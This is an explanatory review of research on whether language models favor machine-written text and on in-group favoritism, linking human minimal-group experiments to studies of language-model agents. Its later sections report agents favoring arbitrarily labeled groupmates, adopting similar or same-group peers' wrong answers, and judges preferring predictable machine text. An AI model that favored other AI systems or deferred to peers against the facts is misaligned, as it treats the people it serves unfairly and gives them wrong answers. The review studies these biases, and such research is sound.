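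Older evidence suggests that raters don't simply want easy text. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer more or less assertively and in simpler or more complex language. Raters tended to give higher quality scores to answers that were more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) and more complex (0.53). They also missed more factual errors in assertive answers. An answer full of technical terms may be hard for a rater to read but predictable to a model because it is typical of expert writing.

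### Other sources of the same preference

Developers usually build a reward model, which predicts ratings, by retraining a language model, so it could also inherit a preference for common wording from that base model, even if raters did nothing to encourage it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that many reward models score common English words higher than rare ones, even after controlling for how positive the words are. The link between word frequency and score was significant in 8 of 10 models when the question contained the word "worst", but in only 2 of 10 when it contained "best". The researchers compare the link to the mere exposure effect and suspect that it comes from the base model.

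Another possible source is the example answers that models imitate before any training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on why models write so many stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias. They traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

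### Two model families followed through post-training

Zhang's derivation is about what a model writes, but favoritism toward machine text also requires the model to prefer predictable text when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested both writing and judging in OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models with a public version from each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

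Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the other family's base model measured their surprisal. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. Nik Khah and Bahreini then fitted this equation to the probability of choosing the first story:

p = a + b × (difference in surprisal) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

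| Version | Surprisal of its stories to the outside model | b when asked which story is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 per token | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 per token | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 |

The stories became more predictable, but almost all of the change came with SFT, before either family was trained on ranked pairs. This suggests that the example answers, rather than the ratings, were the main source. Preference training also had some effect, since the DPO stories were more predictable to each family's fully trained model than the SFT stories were. This is a weak test of human taste, however, because Zephyr's developers took their ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

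Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. Between the base and final versions of OLMo-2, b moved by −0.012. An average pair of stories differed by 0.40 in surprisal per token, so the final judge was about half a percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story. The estimated increase was less than one point for every trained judge. With only ten prompts, the data can't exclude a larger change, but the upper bound was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

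OLMo-2's base model was the only judge with a statistically significant preference for predictable stories. The later versions had similar but less certain estimates. Any preference OLMo-2 has is small and seems to predate post-training, as one would expect of a bias inherited from text.

The two stories in each pair came from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by making pairs with a single version of Zephyr, either by raising the temperature or by picking out its less predictable stories, but both methods produced some incoherent stories. When they read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that did the same might be favoring coherence rather than predictability.

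These results cover two families of small models and one kind of fiction. Every story was machine-written, and no judge read its own family's work. The results don't contradict the link that Awuni's team found between likelihood and judges' choices, because a finished judge can have a preference that post-training didn't create. But they make it less likely that preference training is a major source of such a preference.

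### What people choose without knowing the author

People sometimes prefer machine text when they don't know who wrote it. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. Participants guessed the authorship slightly worse than chance and tended to rate the machine's poems higher. Porter and Machery attribute this partly to the machine's poems being easier to understand, according to Davis's *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). When participants explained their guesses, they wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the machine's.

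Davis agrees with that explanation, although he considers the machine's poems far worse. He notes that most of the poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and suspects that Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. The experiment didn't vary how easy the poems were, so ease is a plausible explanation offered after the fact. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

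Preferences for ordinary prose are weaker. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from online workers on rephrased encyclopedia entries, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. When the texts had no labels, people chose the machine text slightly more than half the time. But they had to guess which text was human before choosing, so they were already thinking about authorship.

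*The human-authorship halo* avoids that problem because its unlabeled condition never mentioned AI. The 556 participants read pairs of passages that retold the same incident in a given style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. They chose GPT-4's as the better match for the style 55.3% of the time.

Preference for machine text depends on the reader. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and 2024 models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. For writing quality, 516 college-educated readers preferred the machine excerpts (odds ratio 1.82), while 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human ones (0.13). On the researchers' scale, these ratios mean the general readers chose the machine excerpt about 57% of the time and the trained readers about a quarter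 of the time. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did.

After ChatGPT was trained further on an author's complete works, the trained readers now chose its excerpts for quality 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The additional training had removed many clichés, and a detector that had caught 97% of the earlier machine excerpts caught only 3% of the new ones. The trained readers, at least, had evidently objected to a style that further training could remove.

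### What labels do to human readers

Labels change people's choices more than the texts do. Both studies that used labels had one condition with true labels and one with swapped labels. The table shows the share of choices in which people picked the machine text.

| Text | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia entries | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
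| Persuasive paragraphs | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary passages | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The texts were the same in every condition, so the differences reflect what people believed about who wrote them. The effect also appears with newer models and across many samples. In 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, published in 2026 as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it.

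A lower rating may not change what people do. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by a machine. People rated the story lower when it had the machine label, but they spent as long reading it and would give up as much money or work to finish reading it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

Authorship labels probably don't affect most of the ratings used in training. Raters usually compare two answers that both came from models, so a dislike of machine authorship would count equally against both. For the same reason, their choices can't directly teach a model to prefer machines to people, though they can teach it to prefer features that machine text happens to have.

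### Why a preference needs a human baseline

Laurito's team counted a preference for machine text as bias only where it exceeded people's own. Without that comparison, a result that looks neutral can be misleading. In the experiment with Queneau's passages, 13 models chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time without labels, but people chose it 55.3% of the time, so the models favored the human passages by 5.9 points more than people did.

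Human raters who serve as a baseline for a model must not know who wrote the texts. If they do, their dislike of the machine label lowers the baseline and makes an unbiased model look biased. The raters should also resemble the people whose decisions the model is replacing. A model that chose machine fiction 57% of the time would match Chakrabarty's general readers but exceed the trained readers by about 30 percentage points. A human baseline also doesn't show which text is better, so checking the model against correct answers is preferable where they exist.

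The baseline is also a problem for the inheritance explanation, because a model that copied human taste exactly would choose machine text no more often than people do. To explain a stronger preference in models, training would have to exaggerate the taste. That could easily happen, because if a small majority of raters prefers the more familiar answer in each pair, a judge that always sides with the majority will choose the familiar answer every time.

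But in Laurito's study, six research assistants usually chose the human product listings over GPT-4's, while the models usually chose GPT-4's. Exaggerating the human preference would have led the models to choose the human listings. The models could still have inherited their preference from raters if the people who rated their answers in training had different tastes from the research assistants, or if people like a style in a chatbot's answer that they dislike in a product listing. Developers could test both possibilities by asking their own raters to choose between the unlabeled listings.

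## Arbitrary groups in people

In-group favoritism is the other human bias that might explain AI favoritism toward machines. Much of the evidence about its causes comes from studies of minimal groups, which psychologists began around 1970 to find out how little people need to have in common before they favor one another.

Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz published one of the earliest experiments on arbitrary groups in 1969. As Brown recounts in *Prejudice* (2011), they divided Dutch schoolchildren who didn't know each other into a green group and a blue group. Some children learned that a coin toss would decide which group got new transistor radios, and these children rated members of their own group more favorably. Others heard nothing about radios, and their ratings showed no clear bias. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to cause bias, but they withdrew this conclusion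 after a larger control group showed some.

### Tajfel's experiments

Henri Tajfel tried to create groups whose members shared nothing but a label. His first experiment, published in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), used 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol. They guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another experiment, 48 boys chose between abstract paintings and joined a group named after Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The boys thought their answers determined their group, but the experimenters assigned them at random.

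Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys. He saw only their code numbers and groups, such as "member 74 of the Klee group". The boys knew each other from school, but they could not tell who had which number. A boy could never give money to himself, and the others would not learn his choices. At the end, he received whatever they had given him.

### What the payoff matrices measure

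The boys chose from printed matrices, each a row of paired amounts. In one matrix that Brown reprints, the pairs ranged from 18 points for a Klee boy and 5 for a Kandinsky boy to 5 for the Klee boy and 18 for the Kandinsky boy. Every pair added up to 23, so one boy could gain only if the other lost. More than 70% of the boys favored their own group, and the average choice gave the boy from the chooser's group between 13 and 14 points.

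When the total is fixed, a boy who wants the most for his own group will choose the same pair as a boy who wants the widest gap between the groups. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) used other matrices to separate these aims. In one, a boy in the Kandinsky group had 13 pairs to choose from. The table shows six of them.

| Own group | Other group | Total | Own group's lead |
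|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | +5 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

A boy who wants the largest total, or the most for his own group, should choose 19/25, and one who wants to be fair should choose 13/13. The only reason to choose 7/1 is to put his own group as far ahead as possible, even though this gives its member 12 fewer points than 19/25 would.

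Each boy also saw the matrix with the groups swapped. The pair in the top row then gave 25 points to his own group and 19 to the other, so it offered the largest total, the most for his own group and the largest lead. A boy who cared only about the lead would therefore move from one end of the matrix to the other, while a boy with any of the other aims would choose the same pair both times. Psychologists use such shifts to calculate "pull scores". *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) used these scores to work out each person's main strategy.

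In the version shown in the table, the average choice fell between 13/13 and 12/11. It gave the boy's own group 6 to 7 points less than the most it could have had, but a boy who only wanted equal shares would also have given up 6. The average would be about the same if eleven boys in twelve chose 13/13 and the twelfth chose 7/1. A Lumen Learning textbook illustrates the experiment with a choice of 8/3 over 13/13, which is much more extreme than the average.

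Across all the matrices, however, Tajfel and colleagues found that the wish for the largest difference between the groups most clearly influenced the boys' choices. Their own group's gain also had an effect, but the groups' combined total had no significant effect. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, add that participants came closer to the largest total when both recipients belonged to their own group than when both belonged to the other, even though their own group gained nothing from their being less generous.

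### Groups assigned openly by chance

Boys who thought they shared a taste for Klee might have favored one another because people like those who resemble them. In 1973 Michael Billig and Tajfel tested this explanation by telling participants that their groups were assigned at random, and the participants still favored their own group. According to Tajfel and Turner, belonging to a random group influenced people's choices more than sharing a taste did when the experimenters did not describe those who shared it as a group.

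### Four explanations

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves and that part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group looks good only in comparison with another. In the experiment, money is the only basis for comparison, so people use it to put their own group ahead. This explains why the boys would give up points to stay ahead of the other group.

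In *Self-Anchoring and Differentiation Processes In the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Cadinu and Rothbart propose that people can favor their own group without a wish to win. People know nothing about a new group except that they are in it, so they assume its other members resemble them. Since most people think well of themselves, they also think well of the group. They then assume the other group is different, which makes it seem worse.

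Toshio Yamagishi argues that people expect members of a group to help one another. They help members of their own group because they expect help from someone in it or want to keep a good reputation within it. In his account, they need not care more about members of their own group than about anyone else. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* describes this explanation as based on beliefs, whereas social identity theory is based on preferences.

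Finally, people may have learned a norm that one should side with one's own group, and may take being sorted into groups in an experiment as a sign that the norm applies. Tajfel first explained his results this way but later found the explanation uninformative, because it didn't predict when people would discriminate.

The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | If other people's choices can't affect one's own pay | If the recipient doesn't know the giver's group | If the giver has low self-esteem |
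|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity | Favoritism remains | Favoritism remains | More favoritism, to raise self-esteem |
| Extension of one's self-image | Favoritism remains | Favoritism remains | Less favoritism |
| Expected return | Favoritism disappears | Favoritism disappears | No clear prediction |
| Norm | Favoritism remains if the norm still seems to apply | Favoritism may weaken | No clear prediction |

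### Fixing participants' own pay

Tajfel's boys couldn't pay themselves, but they depended on one another for money. Suppose every boy gives 14 points to his own group and 9 to the other. Each boy then gets 14 points from boys in his own group and 9 from boys in the other, for an average of 11.5. If his own group shared equally while the other group kept favoring itself, his average would fall to 10.25. He therefore has a reason to hope his group will favor its members, although his own choice can't make the others do so.

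Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, argued that participants favor their own group as if doing so would bring them more money. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (2015) describes the two conditions Karp and colleagues used to test this. One repeated Tajfel's design, and participants favored their own group. In the other, participants knew they would receive a fixed sum whatever anyone else chose, and they did not favor their own group.

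This directly challenges social identity theory, because a fixed payment doesn't stop people from wanting their group to do better than the other. But the result has not always held up. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, cite a 1996 study by André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis as evidence against the role of expected return. In that study, participants who no longer depended on the others discriminated as much as those who still did.

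Expected return also has trouble explaining why boys would accept fewer points for their own group to put it ahead of the other. A boy who hopes his group will be generous to its members should want them to receive as much as possible, which means choosing 19/25 in the matrix above. He also has no obvious reason to be less generous to two members of the other group when no one in his own group is involved.

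### Whether the recipient knows

Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested whether people favor their own group because they expect something in return. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result, and varied what the recipient knew. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, report that givers favored their own group only when the recipient knew which group the giver belonged to. Givers who cared more about their own group should have favored it whether or not the recipient knew.

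*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a similar result from a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two people choose separately whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Participants cooperated more with members of their own group only when they believed their partner knew the two of them shared a group.

A recipient in a dictator game can't return the favor, so expected return can explain the first result only if givers cared about their reputation. Yamagishi's theory allows for this, because people who depend on a group in everyday life may protect their reputation in it out of habit, even in an anonymous experiment. This makes the theory harder to refute, since habit could also explain favoritism that brings no return. But the theory still predicts that favoritism depends on what the recipient knows.

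It also predicts that people should favor their group mainly when others can see what they do. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021) tested this with real nations instead of minimal groups. Contrary to the prediction, people cooperated more with their compatriots than with foreigners in private as well as in public.

### The size of the effect

The most useful summary of these experiments is *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu. It covers minimal and real groups, in situations where helping someone means giving something up. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32).

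The effect was larger when people's outcomes depended on one another, as in a prisoner's dilemma (d = 0.42), than when they did not, as in a dictator game (d = 0.19). It was also larger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time rather than in turn. The difference came from extra help for people's own group, not from a wish to harm the other group.

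These results support expected return as a major cause of favoritism, but the studies differed in many ways besides whether outcomes were linked, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment like Karp's. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* reports that favoritism doesn't appear in dictator games because the players' outcomes aren't linked, but the meta-analysis found a small average effect in those games. Something other than expected return may cause that effect, such as social identity, a favorable self-image, a norm or concern for reputation.

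The boys were handing out the experimenters' money, whereas people in the meta-analysis had to give up something of their own. This may explain the apparent conflict between the boys' wish for the largest difference and the finding about harm. A person may be willing to put a rival group behind when they lose nothing by it, but have little interest in doing so at their own expense.

### Self-esteem as cause and result

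If people favor their group to feel better about themselves, favoritism should raise their self-esteem. Lemyre and Smith (1985) found that it did, and that completing a different experimental task did not. They suggest that being put in a group may threaten people's self-esteem, in which case favoritism restores it after the experiment has lowered it.

It is less clear that low self-esteem makes people discriminate. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) combined 103 effect sizes, with more than 15,000 participants for each of the two relationships studied. People with high self-esteem tended to like their own groups more. If people favored their groups to make up for low self-esteem, one would expect the opposite. The result fits better with the idea that people extend a good opinion of themselves to their group, although belonging to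 a group they like could also raise their self-esteem.

In 2005 Richard Gramzow and Lowell Gaertner found the same link in newly formed groups, where people with higher self-esteem rated their new group more highly. The group had no history, so it could hardly have been the source of their self-esteem. But while extending one's self-image to a group may explain the better ratings, it doesn't by itself explain why people would pay to put the group ahead.

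Research on status is also inconclusive. Social identity theory suggests that members of low-status groups should discriminate more, since they have more to make up for. Pechar and Kranton found that these members discriminated more in some studies and less in a few, while other studies had mixed results.

### Norms and what participants think the experimenter wants

Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt objected in 1974 that participants may discriminate because they think the experimenter expects it, since the instructions mention little about the recipients except their groups. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants questioned afterward had no shared idea of the right way to behave. Only a few had guessed the hypothesis, and they didn't always act on it. Tajfel and Turner also asked why such a hint should lead people to compete, when it could as easily have led them to share equally or get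 as much as possible from the experimenter.

That reply weakens the idea that participants were trying to please the experimenter, but not the idea that they were following a norm. A widespread norm of loyalty would explain why competition is so easy to trigger, and people may follow it without being able to state it.

Experiments that remind people of a norm give more direct evidence. Pechar and Kranton reviewed 84 minimal group studies from 1970 to 2015 in which participants handed out money, points or other rewards. Reminding people of loyalty or competition usually increased discrimination, and reminding them of equality reduced it. Discrimination also increased when people identified more strongly with their group, for example because they had chosen it or because its members would share the same fate.

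To reach these conclusions, Pechar and Kranton gave each study a score of 1 if a factor increased discrimination, 0 if it did not and 0.5 if the evidence was mixed, then averaged the scores. The average reflects how often studies found an effect, but not how large it was. In the studies they scored, group members who could talk before dividing the rewards, and so settle on their own norm, did not discriminate more, which doesn't fit a simple norm of favoritism.

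Norms can also change during an experiment. Durrheim and colleagues had people in minimal groups interact over time and found that favoritism rose or fell depending on how unequal the groups were at the start. They suggest that participants may have developed norms as they interacted, or responded to changes in the relationship between the groups. An experiment with a single round of choices can't detect either process.

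### Minimal groups in other countries

According to Brown, researchers had replicated the minimal group effect more than 20 times in several countries by the early 1980s. But Pechar and Kranton note that most participants were white, middle-class and Western, and that many were students.

In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), participants' odds of choosing to help another person were 4.57 times as high when that person belonged to their own group. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the study's groups as minimal. At those odds, someone who helped half of the out-group members they met would help about 82% of in-group members. This favoritism appeared in every country, though its size varied considerably. Generous participants discriminated more than selfish ones, perhaps because selfish people give little to anyone.

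Culture seems to matter, but it is hard to say how. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that Americans showed more bias than Japanese participants in a 2014 study by Carl Falk and colleagues. *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children* explains why the opposite result would also have been plausible. People in a collectivist culture may feel more loyalty to any group they join, or their existing ties may be so secure that a group an experimenter invents means little to them. A norm of loyalty could therefore increase or reduce favoritism toward a minimal group, depending on which groups people think the norm covers.

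### A self, a return or a norm

Social identity theory requires the most of the four explanations, because it assumes a self that includes the group and whose worth can rise or fall. Tajfel and Turner write that a person must identify with the group, not just be defined as a member by others. A language model that answers that it is an AI has classified itself correctly, but this doesn't show that its self-image depends on how AI systems compare with people. The explanation that people extend their self-image to their group requires less. A model would need a favorable description of itself and a tendency to apply it to similar systems, but it wouldn't need to want those systems to win.

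To expect a return for favoring their own group, people must have something to gain from others and believe that those others know about the shared membership. The models in Laurito's study met neither condition when they chose between product listings, because a listing's author could not reward them and would never learn who had made the choice. A model could still have copied a habit from people who do expect a return, as Yechiam and Tarabeih's models copied a preference for Tenits.

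Following a norm requires only a learned rule and a sign that it applies. Human writing contains many examples of loyalty to one's group, so a model could learn the rule without having self-esteem or anything to gain. But it would also have to treat other machines as its group, and the same writing contains strong norms of fairness. Tajfel's boys followed both norms, which is why their average choice was so close to an even 13/13.

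## Arbitrary groups among language-model agents

Several experiments have sorted language-model agents into groups as arbitrary as Tajfel's. Each agent is a copy of a model that acts in a simulation and reads a record of its earlier dealings with others. Because the experimenters control everything an agent reads, they can hide a group label or replace an agent's entire history, which Tajfel could not do with schoolboys who knew one another.

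### Labels and trust

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, labeled ten agents Kappa and ten Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions. The actions changed the agents' trust in each other, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating added 0.20, a compliment added 0.15, a neutral response changed nothing and criticism subtracted 0.15. The other two actions were offering an alliance and gossiping. Lee then calculated each agent's bias:

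bias = average trust in its own group − average trust in the other group

The study used six post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran 20 simulations for each model in each condition. When the prompts hid the labels of the agents' partners, the average bias was within 0.008 of zero for every model. When the prompts showed the labels, it ranged from 0.014 for OLMo 2 to 0.100 for Qwen3. Qwen3's agents chose compliments and cooperation more often with their own group, by about 15 percentage points each, and neutral responses 30 points more often with the other group. No model criticized or gossiped more when the prompts showed the labels. As in Balliet's meta-analysis of people, the bias came from extra help for the agent's own group, not from harm to the other. Counting the agents' actions without tracking who received them would not reveal this bias.

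The final trust scores depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Each agent saw its current trust in every peer, and a compliment raised trust in both directions, so a small early difference could grow. Late in a simulation, an agent might favor a peer because of a high trust score rather than the label. Lee therefore treats the agents' choices on each turn as the better measure of the models' behavior.

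Lee also tested whether scarcity makes the bias worse, as some theories of human conflict predict. Agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. The average bias fell in all six models, though barely in two. In Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.033 to 0.009, even though about 85% of that model's actions were compliments, which Lee had not restricted.

Arbitrary labels can also affect which answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) assigned 12 open models to a blue group and showed them seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were blue and 4.2% of the time when they were green. When the models reasoned in writing first, the rates were 8.0% and 4.8%.

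A bias in individual agents doesn't always divide a population. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 simple mathematical learners that come to trust those who agree with them. Some of the learners were biased, so a shared label made any message seem more agreeable to them:

perceived agreement = actual agreement + b × s

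Here b is the strength of the bias, and s is 1 if the two agents share a label and −1 otherwise. Depending on b and on how many agents were biased, the population could split into two camps unrelated to the labels, or into camps that matched the labels in both trust and opinion. With a very strong bias, trust matched the labels whatever the agents' opinions were. These group results come only from the simple learners. In separate tests without group labels, a language model's opinions and trust usually changed in the direction the learning rule predicts.

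### Similar personas instead of labels

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, replaced labels with personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. An agent with a persona answered a question, then read conflicting answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven sets of questions. They kept only the trials in which the agent's first answer was right, and calculated:

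tribe coefficient = P(agent adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(agent adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

When both peers were wrong, agents adopted the similar peer's answer more often in every model and every set of questions. The coefficient grew as the two personas became less alike. When only one peer spoke, agents also accepted the same wrong answer more often if that peer was similar to them. Removing the persona descriptions brought the coefficient close to zero, so the descriptions caused the effect. When only the dissimilar peer was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored that peer.

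These groups are not minimal, however, because their members resemble one another, unlike those in Billig and Tajfel's random groups. Similarity can be informative. For example, a nurse might reasonably trust another nurse on a medical question. A persona is also an instruction to play a particular person, so a model that has learned that people trust others like themselves could show that trust in the role without having any favoritism of its own.

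### Separating the label from the history

Lee's other 2026 study, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, was closer to Tajfel's design. Chen (2026) reports in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that the study's agents made a single allocation between strangers, favored their own group, and did so more strongly when they were in a minority. The agents gave up nothing by giving, which Chen writes is true of every published minimal-group study of language models.

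Chen tested whether this matters, and also separated the effect of a label from that of earlier interactions. The main experiments used fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and six of the tests were repeated on three Claude models. Eight agents formed two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a peer from its own group and a peer from the other. Its log recorded what it had given and received, along with everyone's group. The agent then made a series of separate decisions, without remembering one when it made the next. Three differences summarize the results:

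favoritism = points to own group − points to other group

label effect = favoritism with labels shown − favoritism with labels hidden (both without a history)

history effect = favoritism with a history − favoritism without one (both with labels shown)

In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points and was told in the prompt it would receive nothing regardless of its choice. In the other version, it could keep as many points as it liked.

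| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
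| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving meant keeping fewer points. Small changes to the prompt also affected how agents split the points. In one test, agents gave all ten points to one peer in more than half of the free decisions. Deleting the sentence saying that they would receive nothing reduced this share to 25%, and letting them keep points reduced it to zero. Chen concludes that a free split leads a model to act out its group membership.

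Part of the drop occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In the same test, agents kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6. With six points left to give, that gap means about 4.3 for the peer in the agent's own group and 1.7 for the other. The agent's own group still got 72% of what it gave away, although Chen describes the split as almost even. The label therefore matters less when agents can keep points, but the drop from 6 points to 2 exaggerates the change.

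### What the agents learned from ten rounds

In the costly version, a history increased favoritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. The effect grew with the number of rounds and then leveled off, after only two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra. It also extended to strangers who carried a group's label but had never played.

The same arithmetic affects these figures, because agents became more generous after playing together. Without a history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. With a history, all but two models kept less than 3. Suppose an agent first keeps 7 points, gives 2.5 to its own group and gives 0.5 to the other, so that its favoritism is 2. If it later gives away all ten points, its favoritism rises to 6.7, even though its own group receives the same proportion of the points given away. The history effect can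 therefore reflect greater generosity as well as bias.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, taking it from 3.77 to −0.10. But in nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried.

Agents with a history favored their own group even when the prompt no longer showed labels. A lasting attachment to the group could explain this, or the agents could have looked up each peer's group by finding its name in their logs. Chen tested this by giving the same peers new names. With the labels still hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. When the labels were visible, new names made no difference in 11 models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points in the others. Agents apparently need either a label or a familiar name to tell which peers belong to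 their group.

Chen's result agrees with Lee's trust study, although Chen presents it as a correction. In the hidden condition, Lee's agents never saw their partners' labels, so they had no record from which to work out anyone's group, and they showed no bias.

### Histories written by the experimenter

To find out what agents learn from a history, Chen replaced the real logs with four scripted ones. In the first, each group favored itself; in the second, everyone split the points evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the insider the agent now had to consider had always been stingy to it, and the outsider had always been generous. The table shows favoritism in the costly version with the labels hidden.

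| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 | −7.45 |
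| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favoritism nearly disappeared after a history of even giving, and every model gave more to the other group after its own group had done so. Greater generosity can't explain this reversal, so it is much stronger evidence than the history effect alone. When the group's habits conflicted with an individual's record, 11 of the OpenAI models favored a generous member of the other group, while the four smallest favored a stingy member of their own.

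Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, use labels to apply that behavior to strangers, and make exceptions for individuals with a different record. Another possible explanation is that agents repay those who were generous to them. An agent's log held only the allocations it had taken part in, so it learned about the others' habits largely from how they had treated it. Where each group had favored itself, an agent that gave more to its own group would also be repaying the peers who had been generous to it.

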